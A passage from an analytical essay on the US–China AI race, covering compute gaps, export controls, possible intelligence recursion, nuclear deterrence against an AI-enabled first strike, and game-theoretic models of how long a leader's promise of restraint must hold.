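Computing power is the largest barrier to catching up. Estimates of the American advantage range from seven to one (Wang) to nine to one (Parrack), and spending plans suggest that it will not disappear soon. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

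More computing power lets a company run more experiments, but research does not speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times faster, roughly the square root of the increase. On that estimate, American companies could spend part of their time on safety and still keep pace.

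A leader with more computing power may also keep its advantage after the follower has matched its best model. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, in its economy or its armed forces.

The American government is trying to preserve this advantage with export controls. It cracked down on chip smuggling into China about a year ago, and Chinese companies turned to renting chips in other countries. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres in Brazil and four South-East Asian countries need a licence if Chinese customers use their advanced chips. Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain one. According to Parekh, Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centres and used those chips to train Kimi K3. The company has already dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia.

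Secrecy is the second barrier, and it has become more effective. Since September, OpenAI and Anthropic have policed distillation much more aggressively. Chinese researchers say the newest American models produce text with a hidden statistical fingerprint and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

Some early signs suggest that these measures are working. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Z.AI, a Chinese developer, missed its November date for a new flagship model partly because of the safeguards against distillation, and that the chip rule could delay the model until at least early 2027. Tencent has also said that its next model will be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). But Z.AI released a smaller model in November, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. A few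 delays in one autumn can't show how large the gap will be in 2028.

China could eventually replace American chips with its own, but this would probably take years, since Nvidia's chips provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei's output this year. American export controls may lengthen the American lead until then, but they may also give Chinese chipmakers a captive market. The longer lead matters more than the help to Chinese chipmakers only if the United States can do something decisive before the replacements arrive.

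How long the lead lasts also depends on how much of China's progress is its own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies get from domestic chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggling, distillation and other routes. If most of China's progress comes from the United States, then China will slow down when the United States does, and may find it much harder to overtake the United States than to stay close behind. A steady six-month gap is poor evidence that China could ever take the lead.

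### Could AI research make a short lead permanent?

Every measurement so far of how long AI leads last comes from a period in which people directed most AI research. Those who think a lead could become permanent expect this to change. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that because AI systems can help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He presented this as a possibility while arguing for export controls, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

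Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more confident in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in 1991. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who defend threats of sabotage in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), also worry chiefly about intelligence recursion, fearing that a state that achieves it first could pull so far ahead that its rivals would have no chance to respond.

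A short lead in AI could matter much more once AI speeds up research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI systems take over research and make it ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made as much progress as it would once have made in five years. If the follower's research also becomes ten times faster, it remains six months behind, but that gap now represents five years of progress at the old rate. A six-month lead that hardly mattered before might now be enough to defeat the follower's defences.

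This lead is still not permanent, since the follower reaches every level six months after the leader. It lasts only if something stops the follower from advancing. The leader might use those six months to lock in its advantage by disarming the follower or sabotaging its AI programme. Or the follower might have too little computing power to start its own recursive self-improvement, or might have depended on distilling models that the leader no longer lets outsiders use.

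In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If AI led 26 per cent of the work and did that share instantly, while people did the rest at their usual speed, research would take 74 per cent of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly. The last few tasks left to people, or experiments that take a long time to run, would therefore limit the overall speed. The calculation leaves out useful work that nobody would have done without AI, which could make the real speed-up larger.

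The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is more striking. If AI takes over the remaining tasks at a similar rate, the bottleneck could disappear soon. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The forecasters have thought hard about the question, but we can infer little from their forecast about what would happen between two states afterwards.

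In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri takes the opposite view, arguing that countries give up safety rules for an advantage that will soon be gone. Abiri points out that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This is good evidence that leads have been short, but weaker evidence about leads during an intelligence recursion, because American companies were selling access to their best models at the time and Chinese companies could learn from them. A company in the middle of a recursion would have much more reason to keep its best systems to itself.

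Diminishing returns are a better argument against permanence. Progress may become harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so that ten times the effort no longer brings ten times the improvement. The leader would then slow down first, and the follower would narrow the gap. *Against racing to AGI* adds that each further improvement may be worth less to a state that already has very capable systems. In the example above, five years' worth of improvement would be alarming if it let the leader find every submarine, but fairly harmless if both sides could already find submarines about as well as physics allows.

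Theft could also undo a lead of this kind, since a follower that stole an automated researcher could start its own recursion. It would have perhaps a ninth of the computing power to run the same system, so by Parrack's square-root relationship it would progress about a third as fast. That is a serious handicap, but the follower would still be much better off than if it had no automated researchers.

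On this evidence, if a leader did nothing except stay ahead, its rivals would probably reach each level within a year or so of the leader, with or without a recursion. A recursion could still make that year matter because of what the leader could do in it. Rivals might also make up for some of the gap with strengths outside AI.

### What China expects

A follower decides whether to wait or attack based on when it expects to catch up, and that expectation may be far from accurate. Prominent Chinese experts mostly describe the gap as small. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind in large models before DeepSeek's breakthrough. He said the gap had since narrowed to two or three months, or about one generation of models.

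Others are more cautious. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese telecommunications research academy, considers Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker at harder reasoning and tool use. These weaknesses may help explain the longer lag in cyber tests, since hacking requires a lot of both skills. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, says that China still has to catch up in advanced chips and the basic design of AI systems, and needs more breakthroughs of its own.

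These are public statements in a state newspaper, and the people who made them may have reasons to sound hopeful. The estimate from inside DeepSeek is more useful because the researchers made it for each other. They put the gap at three to six months, somewhat more than Zhang did, and thought it could reach nine. But they made that estimate before the November chip rule, and the mood has since worsened. One researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training.

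If Chinese leaders share the earlier view, they have good reason to be patient, because they expect to match any American system within months. American controls weaken that reason, because each measure that lengthens the lead also lengthens the time China would have to trust American restraint. A government that sees itself losing one way to catch up after another may decide that waiting has become more dangerous.

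So far Beijing has not behaved as if it expected to be dominated soon. According to Parekh, it has been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. A government that expected the next two years to decide the contest would presumably want every chip it could get. Blocking imports makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest and does not want to depend on a supplier that Washington controls. In *China is running multiple AI races*, Brookings likewise describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of limits on what they can build.

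The idea of runaway AI progress seems to have reached official circles in China. In November 2026, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Fear of losing control of AI is different from fear of losing a war to the United States, but officials who take an intelligence explosion seriously can no longer dismiss an American one as science fiction, which Rendall and colleagues thought they might do.

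Chinese researchers can test only the models that American companies release. If recursive self-improvement began inside an American company, the Chinese government might keep planning for a six-month gap while the real gap grew to several years of progress. It might also suspect such a breakthrough when none had happened, and public test scores could not prove it wrong.

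## How could a rival offset an AI lead without matching it?

A lead in AI models endangers a rival only if the leader can turn it into power, which takes weapons, factories and trained forces as well as software. A rival that can't match the leader's models can still try to keep the leader from turning them into power.

### Nuclear retaliation

North Korea shows how much a weak state can achieve this way. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic strength, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, yet they can rarely make it do anything it strongly objects to.

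In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons could let a rival offset an AI lead. In earlier wars, a state generally had to beat its enemy's army before it could threaten the people behind it, so size and wealth mattered a great deal. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even while its army is losing. Fearon compares the old contest to a wrestling match and the new one to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it would if its survival were at stake. Nuclear weapons therefore limit what a leader can take, but the lead still has some value because the weaker side's threats are less credible in smaller disputes.

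To escape retaliation, a leader would have to destroy the follower's weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 30, enough to devastate many of the leader's largest cities. If each warhead's survival were independent of the others', the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one to have even odds of destroying all 600. In practice, warheads survive in groups. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry as many as 200, so missing a single submarine could leave the follower with enough warheads to retaliate.

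Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, writes that a 95 per cent effective strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. But "95 per cent effective" could also mean a 95 per cent chance of destroying everything, which is more tempting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* gives a formula for this case. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds completely, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and *I* the cost of the attempt. The prize from winning has to be worth at least

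*V* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π.

With π at 0.95 and *I* small, *V* is about a nineteenth of *D*. A leader who cared only about the average outcome would therefore run a one-in-twenty risk of national ruin for a fairly modest prize. A more cautious leader would want much better odds, and could not check that π was really 0.95 and not 0.6.

Many academics think the ability to destroy only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal in a first strike is not worth having, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating. American policy has long taken the other view, called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy thinks the amount of damage a country would accept is a political question, not a technological one. If American leaders believe in damage limitation, AI could give them some extra leverage over China well before it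 gave them a perfect first strike.

### Could AI find every weapon?

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of the faint wakes they leave on the surface. But the submarines' owner can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Fearon's co-author Andrew Lim has suggested that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could move them to large lakes such as Baikal or Superior.

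China and Russia carry missiles on trucks. AI could search satellite images for the trucks much faster than human analysts can. But even without advanced AI, either country can hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks or drive the real ones faster.

Fearon's main objection is that a disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. The defender can also make some choices by coin toss, which even a superintelligence could not predict. *Perry World House's International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that in war generally, enemies learn to be unpredictable and even a perfect intelligence can lose.

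Pimpale thinks AI could make a first strike affordable by cutting the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. A country leading in AI could then afford radar satellites that watch the whole ocean, lasers that detect submarines up to 200 metres down, and underwater drones to follow them. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the moral objection to launching one.

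Pimpale's evidence supports less than a tenfold saving. Research and administration make up roughly half of spending at one American rocket company and 70 per cent at another. If AI made all of that work free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale expects some of this, because the price of many components reflects the cost of designing and testing them, and thinks military products have more waste to remove. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet shown savings on this scale.

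Missile defence would need even larger savings. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably stop one North Korean missile, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. At $100,000 each, the low price in Pimpale's illustration, they would cost $160 million. A follower could overwhelm them by launching many missiles from one place. It could also avoid them with nuclear torpedoes, such as the Poseidon that Russia is developing, or by smuggling bombs into the leader's cities.

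Winter-Levy worries more about cyberattack, because AI is already improving quickly at it and the leader would not need to build a fleet of satellites first. An attack on command networks might delay retaliation long enough for the leader to find and destroy the remaining weapons. However, some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to launch automatically if its leaders were dead. An attacker also could not test its malware on the real networks without risking discovery.

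The United States once had a partial advantage of this kind. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, its navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, the advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike, and it faded as the Soviet Union adapted.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between Fearon's and Pimpale's. On this view, nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which helps only if the state can use it to improve its own AI. China probably could, and could then use that AI to protect its weapons. Russia has many more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its position might slowly weaken even if nobody attacked it. The AI leader might also take what it wanted in steps too small to justify a nuclear war.

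The sceptics have the stronger argument for the next several years, at least where a first strike requires new hardware. They are less convincing about the 2030s, because they are reasoning about machines that nobody has built. But even an imperfect deterrent can give the follower a reason to wait. In the earlier example, where war at the leader's peak destroyed only 5 per cent of the prize, the follower could keep at most 0.15 by waiting, compared with 0.20 from attacking now. If its surviving weapons raised the destruction to 12 per cent, it could keep up to 0.21, and waiting would be better.

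### Putting weaker AI to better use

A follower may gain more from a weaker model if it puts it to use sooner. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, but its armed forces take three years to adopt each new system while the follower's take two. The follower would then field each level of AI six months before the leader. A one-year difference in adoption time is quite possible, because armed forces have to test new systems, rewrite their plans and retrain people, and better models only partly speed this up.

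A rival could also offset an AI lead economically. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) divides the competition into five races: developing the most advanced AI, adopting AI across the economy, using it in the armed forces, supplying it to the rest of the world, and avoiding a large-scale disaster. The benefits of AI build up over years, and accidents reduce them, so a country that lost the race to develop the most advanced AI could later overtake the winner if it used AI more safely. Jackson illustrates this with hypothetical futures, which show how a follower could recover but not how likely that is.

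China seems to care more than the United States about adoption. A Brookings analysis from June 2026 found that China concentrates on bringing AI into manufacturing, education, health care and research, while the American technology industry pays more attention to human-level AI. According to IT之家's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026), which reported the analysis, 84 per cent of Chinese respondents in one survey were excited about AI products, compared with 38 per cent of Americans. Excitement may make adoption easier, but it is weak evidence of how much factories and armies use AI. China also has far less computing power than the United States for running AI.

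Chinese developers have had more visible success abroad because many of their open-weight models are cheap to run. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained in November 2026 that even American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, had adopted Chinese models. Mazarr says Chinese experts see open models as a long-term way to gain influence over the world's AI networks, even if the models are less powerful.

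A lack of trust may limit that influence. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most respondents in a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China still did worse on trust. Open models also give China less control than a cloud service would, because it can't switch off a model that a foreign company runs on its own computers. Wide use of its models abroad could bring China allies, customers and a say in technical standards, and could take some revenue from American companies. But it would do little to protect China from an AI-assisted attack in the next few years.

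### Factories, robots and electricity

Better weapon designs are of limited use until a country builds the weapons. Fearon suggests that AI's largest military effect may come from making one country's arms industry much more efficient than anyone else's, an advantage that depends on how well its government and companies can reorganise. If AI makes design cheap for everyone, the country with the best factories may gain most. A country that trails in AI but has a strong industrial base could also mass-produce decoys, mobile launchers and drones to help protect its nuclear forces.

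China has an advantage in some of the relevant industries. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reproduces part of a RAND study of AI developers in China and the United States. Chinese companies more often work on robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy, while American companies more often work on software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity. The Chinese government made robotics and other "embodied" AI a national priority in March 2025 and published national standards for humanoid robots in 2026.

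The RAND study shows which sectors the companies work in, but not how much they produce. Two hundred small robotics companies may matter less than one very good one. The energy figures are even less informative, because the number of companies applying AI to energy is a poor guide to how much electricity China could supply to data centres and factories in a crisis. The study supports the claim that China is building different strengths, but does not show whether they are large enough to offset an American lead.

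Delaney raises a more basic objection, arguing that once AI automates its own development, a small lead could grow quickly into an economic, then an industrial and finally a military advantage. If the leader used superintelligent systems to design factories that built more factories, China's existing plants would give it a head start of a few years, but the leader might eventually outgrow China's industry. Industry is therefore a strong offset only if AI improves production gradually rather than transforming it.

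### Hardening and dispersal

A follower can also make itself harder to hurt. Mazarr calls one version of this Resilient Equilibrium, and proposes it in place of threats to sabotage a rival's AI. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would conceal, disperse and defend its data centres, strengthen its cyber defences and prepare essential services to keep working through an attack. Mazarr expects the promises to be credible mainly because each side would know that an attack would not disable its rival, which could then retaliate.

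*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) offers the United States similar advice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. The strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI weapons. Its aim is to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Both proposals are American, but hardening would serve a follower equally well, and may even matter more to it because it has fewer data centres to lose.

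Mazarr's proposal depends on his forecast of gradual and uneven progress. He argues that so many causes interact in biology and strategic decision-making that much greater intelligence may bring only modest gains there. He adds that even real advances may take years to become useful, because scientists will have to check discoveries and factories will have to make new products. He also thinks that researchers will need designs beyond today's language models, which would open several routes to superintelligence.

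The last of these reasons has held up least well. Mazarr published the essay in February 2026, just before the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose steeply. That rise required no fundamentally new kind of model, so AI research could progress faster than he expected. His point about laboratories and factories still stands, because faster research does not speed up physical work such as construction. Mazarr accepts that leaders might panic if they believed in a sudden threshold, whether or not one existed.

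### Will the offsets arrive in time?

In the timeline used earlier, the leader's advantage begins in two years and ends in five. If the follower starts today, an offset that takes four years to build would cut the dangerous period from three years to two, while one that takes six would arrive too late to help. If the follower waited until the advantage began, even the four-year offset would arrive a year after the danger had passed.

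A rival can put some offsets in place within months, such as disconnecting command systems from outside networks, hanging netting and building decoys. It can patch software even faster. New data centres in protected sites would probably take years, and the first Columbia-class submarine is due to take eleven. Reorganising an economy around AI could take even longer, although China has already started. A follower with little time to respond would have to rely mostly on the nuclear forces, factories and software it already had.

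The leader also needs time to build hardware, which gives the follower time to respond. The US government estimated that its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, would take three years to build, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers that optimistic. A rival could watch the satellites go up and start work on countermeasures. Winter-Levy sees intelligence analysis as an exception, because a rival might not notice the change. If AI let the United States extract much more from data it already collects, China might not realize that its missile trucks had become easier to find. The most dangerous periods are therefore likely to come from advances in software alone, which could give the leader an advantage within months and which the follower might not know to respond to.

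### Offsets that create new dangers

If the leader is getting better at finding a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival's most obvious response is to build more of them. Pimpale thinks this would work in the short term, because the leader would need time to prepare for the additional targets. It could fail later if AI made each interceptor or anti-submarine drone cheaper than the weapon it was meant to defeat, because the rival would then spend more than the leader and still lose the arms race.

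Some of the other responses could make a nuclear war more likely. A follower that feared for its weapons might launch them as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, before confirming that the attack was real. It might let junior officers fire if they lost contact with the capital. Winter-Levy adds that driving missile trucks faster and sending fewer signals would make accidents more likely. Hiding bombs in the leader's cities to deter an attack would be worse, because their discovery could start a war.

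Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident in their second strike. This gives the leader a reason not to weaken the follower's deterrent, even if it could. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. A leader could therefore provoke a nuclear attack by appearing to threaten weapons it could not actually destroy.

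Hardening is less provocative, but inspectors would find concealed and scattered data centres harder to count if the two states later agreed to limit AI. Decoys and offline command systems have fewer drawbacks. They protect the follower without adding a weapon aimed at the leader, and they give the follower's officers more time to check whether an alarm is false.

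## How long must a promise of restraint hold to reassure a rival?

A promise of restraint has to hold until the follower has caught up or put its offsets in place, because until then its safety depends partly on what the leader chooses to do. How long the follower will accept this dependence depends on how likely it thinks a betrayal is in any given month. It may be willing to stay vulnerable for years if the risk looks small, but even a few months may be too long if the risk looks large.

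Patell and Guest explain in some detail how a leader could make such a promise believable. They argue that restraint serves American interests. A preventive war with a strong rival would do the United States great harm even if it won, so giving up the ability to destroy its rivals may be worthwhile if that avoids such a war. They note that at some points in the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

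Private companies build the most advanced American AI, but a government promise would have to cover their systems too. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power, even though a company had built it.

### Why promises weaken as power grows

A promise of restraint made today has to hold even after AI changes the balance of power. Penalties that matter to a state now may seem trivial once AI has made it dominant. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A fine of $1 trillion would hurt any government today. If AI made the leader's economy ten times larger, the same fine would hurt only about as much as $100 billion does now. A state that had overpowered its rivals could also refuse to pay.

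Intentions can also change, which creates the "type shift problem". In game theory, a player's type is a trait the other players cannot see, in this case how much the leader wants to dominate. A new government may be more aggressive than the old one, or the same officials may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. If the leader's advantage began in December 2028 and lasted three years, a new American president would take office only a few weeks into it. No government has held this much power before, so past behaviour is a poor guide and rivals may assume the worst.

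Delaney hopes that AI will greatly improve lie detection, which could make rivals more confident that leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign. That would ease doubts about leaders' present intentions, but it could not show what their successors will want. Regular diplomacy helps a little more with this problem, because officials can keep renewing their assurances and rivals can watch for a change of attitude. But an aggressive government can offer the same assurances as a restrained one.

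### Making a promise expensive to break

Besides promising restraint, a leader can arrange to suffer substantial losses if it breaks its promise, or it can give up the ability to attack. Patell and Guest call the first type of measure "costly signals" and the second "foreclosure guarantees". They divide costly signals into four kinds, following the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive leader? |
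|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Loss of reputation after a public vow | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI follow rules | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Keeping that research going every year | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | A deposit with a third party | Yes, if the deposit is large enough |

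The answers in the last column come from a game that adapts Fearon's work on threats. The leader is either restrained, and gains nothing from dominating the follower, or aggressive, and gains *V*. Only the leader knows which it is. The leader first decides whether to accept a loss, *m*. The follower sees this decision and either attacks, in which case each side loses *c*, or waits. If it waits, the leader becomes dominant and chooses whether to use its advantage.

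When the leader ties its hands, it incurs a penalty *m* only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive leader that values domination at *V* would gain *V* − *m* from betrayal, so it keeps the promise if *m* is at least *V*. The follower then doesn't need to know whether the leader is aggressive, because neither kind of leader would gain by breaking its promise.

It is hard to find a penalty that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seems to benefit. Other governments would lose much of their ability to punish a dominant state. The dominant state would still lose something, because it would have to rule as a hated tyrant when it could have become rich and admired by out-innovating everyone else. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough to make the promise believable.

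The leader cannot reassure the follower by spending money up front if the amount does not depend on what it does later. Suppose that each side would lose 30 in a war and that the follower will attack any leader who does not pay a fee. A restrained leader would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 130, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 100. Any fee too high for the aggressive leader would therefore be too high for the restrained one. Only an aggressive leader would pay a fee between 30 and 130, so an expensive gesture of goodwill might suggest that the leader is aggressive.

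In the basic game, tying hands doesn't reveal the leader's intentions either, because an aggressive leader would always rather make the promise than suffer an attack. This can change if an aggressive leader stands to lose by holding back, because the follower may catch up. Let *r* be the aggressive leader's loss from that prospect. If *m* ≥ *V* + *c* and *r* ≥ *c*, restrained leaders will make the promise and aggressive ones will refuse.

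For example, suppose *r* is 40 and the penalty is 140. An aggressive leader that made the promise would lose 40 by breaking it (a gain of 100 minus the penalty of 140) and 40 by keeping it. It would lose only 30 in a war, so it refuses to promise and the follower attacks. The follower can therefore tell the two kinds of leader apart, but the refusal that reveals an aggressive leader also leads to war. The promise also works only on a leader that fears being overtaken at least as much as it fears war.

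An aggressive leader that promises restraint but fears being overtaken will keep its word only if the penalty for breaking it is at least *V* + *r*, rather than *V*. If *V* is 100 and *r* is 20, the penalty must rise from 100 to 120. An expected end to the lead shortens the time the promise must hold, but it may raise the penalty needed to enforce the promise, unless a temporary lead also gives the leader less to gain.

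Patell and Guest extend the game to a leader whose intentions may change. A follower that would lose *c* in a war and *L* from domination waits only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is at most *c*/*L*. If *c* is 30 and *L* is 100, the limit is 30 per cent. In their game, a penalty of at least *V*, the value the leader places on domination, should also stop a leader who turns aggressive later. The change in intentions matters when the penalty is too small, or when the new leader values domination more than expected. Both seem likely, because nobody knows how to estimate *V*.

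### How long will a follower wait?

In this game, the leader can betray the follower at only one moment. In reality it could do so at any time during the window, and the risk adds up month by month. The calculation below compares the loss from attacking now with the expected loss from waiting, as Patell and Guest do, but the calculation itself is not theirs.

Let *h* be the monthly chance that the leader strikes, *T* the length of the window in months, *L* the follower's loss if the leader strikes, and *c* what it would cost the follower to attack first. The chance that the leader gets through the whole window without striking is e^(−*hT*), so the follower waits if

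(1 − e^(−*hT*))*L* < *c*.

Suppose again that the harm to the follower from attacking would equal 30 per cent of what it stands to lose, so *c*/*L* = 0.3. The follower will tolerate a window of about 36 months if the risk is 1 per cent a month, but less than four months if the risk is 10 per cent a month.

Nine months is a cautious estimate of how long China would need to catch up. It is the top of the range Dan Wang gave in Freedom Frequency, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives it as the most that Chinese models may trail. If the window also lasts nine months, the total risk is about 9 per cent at the lower monthly rate, in which case the follower waits, and about 59 per cent at the higher rate, in which case it attacks.

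| Monthly risk | Longest window the follower accepts | Total risk over 9 months | Total risk over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 months | 9% | 16% |
| 3% | 12 months | 24% | 42% |
| 5% | 7 months | 36% | 59% |
| 10% | 3.6 months | 59% | 83% |

A promise can prevent an attack without being completely believable. With a nine-month window, it only has to bring the monthly risk of disaster below about 4 per cent. The follower would still face a serious chance of disaster, and would wait only because war looked worse.

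The longer the window, the more believable the promise has to be. If the window doubles, the monthly risk that the leader will break its promise has to halve. A follower that sees a risk of 3 per cent a month would wait out a nine-month window but not an 18-month one.

How long the follower would wait depends heavily on how much it would lose by attacking, so a promise good enough to prevent a war may be far from good enough to prevent sabotage. If a war with a nuclear-armed leader would destroy 80 per cent of what the follower stands to lose, the follower would wait about 16 months even at 10 per cent a month. If it could sabotage the leader's AI programme and lose only 5 per cent, it would wait about five months at 1 per cent a month, and only two weeks at 10 per cent.

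The follower may also doubt that an attack would work. If it has only an even chance of stopping the leader, attacking avoids only half of the expected loss, so the follower would accept a total risk of up to 60 per cent instead of 30. It would then be barely willing to wait nine months at the higher monthly rate.

Nobody can measure the monthly risk, and the follower's guess will depend on its view of AI as well as the leader's character. Suppose the follower thinks there is a one-in-three chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, and that the leader would strike at a rate of 10 per cent a month if so. The total risk over nine months is then about 20 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if such an advantage were certainly possible, and the follower waits. If it put the chance below 30 per cent, it would wait however little it trusted the leader. This supports Patell and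 Guest's view that restraint is much more feasible when rivals are unsure about AI. But a visible breakthrough could remove the doubt within days, and a promise that had seemed sufficient would then be too weak.

### When a temporary promise is not enough

The calculation so far assumes that the promise lasts as long as the leader's advantage. Suppose instead that the promise lasts nine months and the advantage lasts twelve. The risk is 1 per cent a month under the promise and 10 per cent a month once it ends. The total risk over the twelve months is about 32 per cent, and the follower attacks at the start. If the promise had covered all twelve months, the total would have been 11 per cent.

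In a worse case than this, an aggressive leader would wait until the day the promise lapsed and then strike. The follower then has to judge how likely it is to still be behind on that day. With a risk of 1 per cent a month until the lapse, it would attack at the start if it saw more than about a 23 per cent chance of needing longer than nine months to catch up.

A follower that bases the length of a promise on its current schedule could plausibly accept one that is too short, because its progress may slow. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to at least double if it loses all access to overseas computing power, The Business Times reported. The leader can also cause such a delay itself by tightening export controls after the follower has agreed to the promise's end date.

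A rival that reaches the leader's present level on schedule may still be unsafe, because the leader will have advanced further by then. Delaney thinks China is unlikely to lose its independence if its AI always stays nearly as good as America's. If so, the promise should last until the gap is small enough to be harmless, which may take much longer than nine months or may never happen.

The leader could shorten the window by slowing down, but the effect again depends on the distinction tilmanr and Schaeffer draw between China's own progress and what it gets from the United States. If China depends heavily on American models and chips, it would slow down too, and the window might hardly shrink.

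How quickly the leader could do harm matters as much as how long the window lasts. If the leader used its advantage to impose harsh terms of trade, the follower would see this and could retaliate or strengthen its defences, but a disarming strike might be over before anyone outside the leader's government knew of it.

Many ordinary checks on governments are too slow to help. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over a first strike, so that a president who wanted to launch one would face more opposition at home. But the War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never became law, would have covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected by the president to last, more than a week. An AI-assisted first strike might meet neither condition. American law also lets a president delay telling Congress about some covert operations.

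If the follower could recover from whatever the leader did, betrayal might mean a loss of 25 instead of 100. It would still lose 30 by attacking, so it would wait even if it were sure of betrayal. A temporary promise is therefore easiest to make when the harm is recoverable, which is also when the follower needs it least. If the harm is permanent, the follower cannot undo one month's damage by catching up the next month.

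Patell and Guest are right that restraint need not last forever, but the penalty for breaking the promise has to last until the advantage is gone, with a generous margin for delay.

### Giving up the ability to attack

A foreclosure guarantee would remove the need to find a large enough penalty. The leader might build AI that lacks the abilities needed to overpower a rival, or AI that has them but refuses to use them that way. If the follower were certain that the guarantee worked, the leader's intentions would no longer matter.

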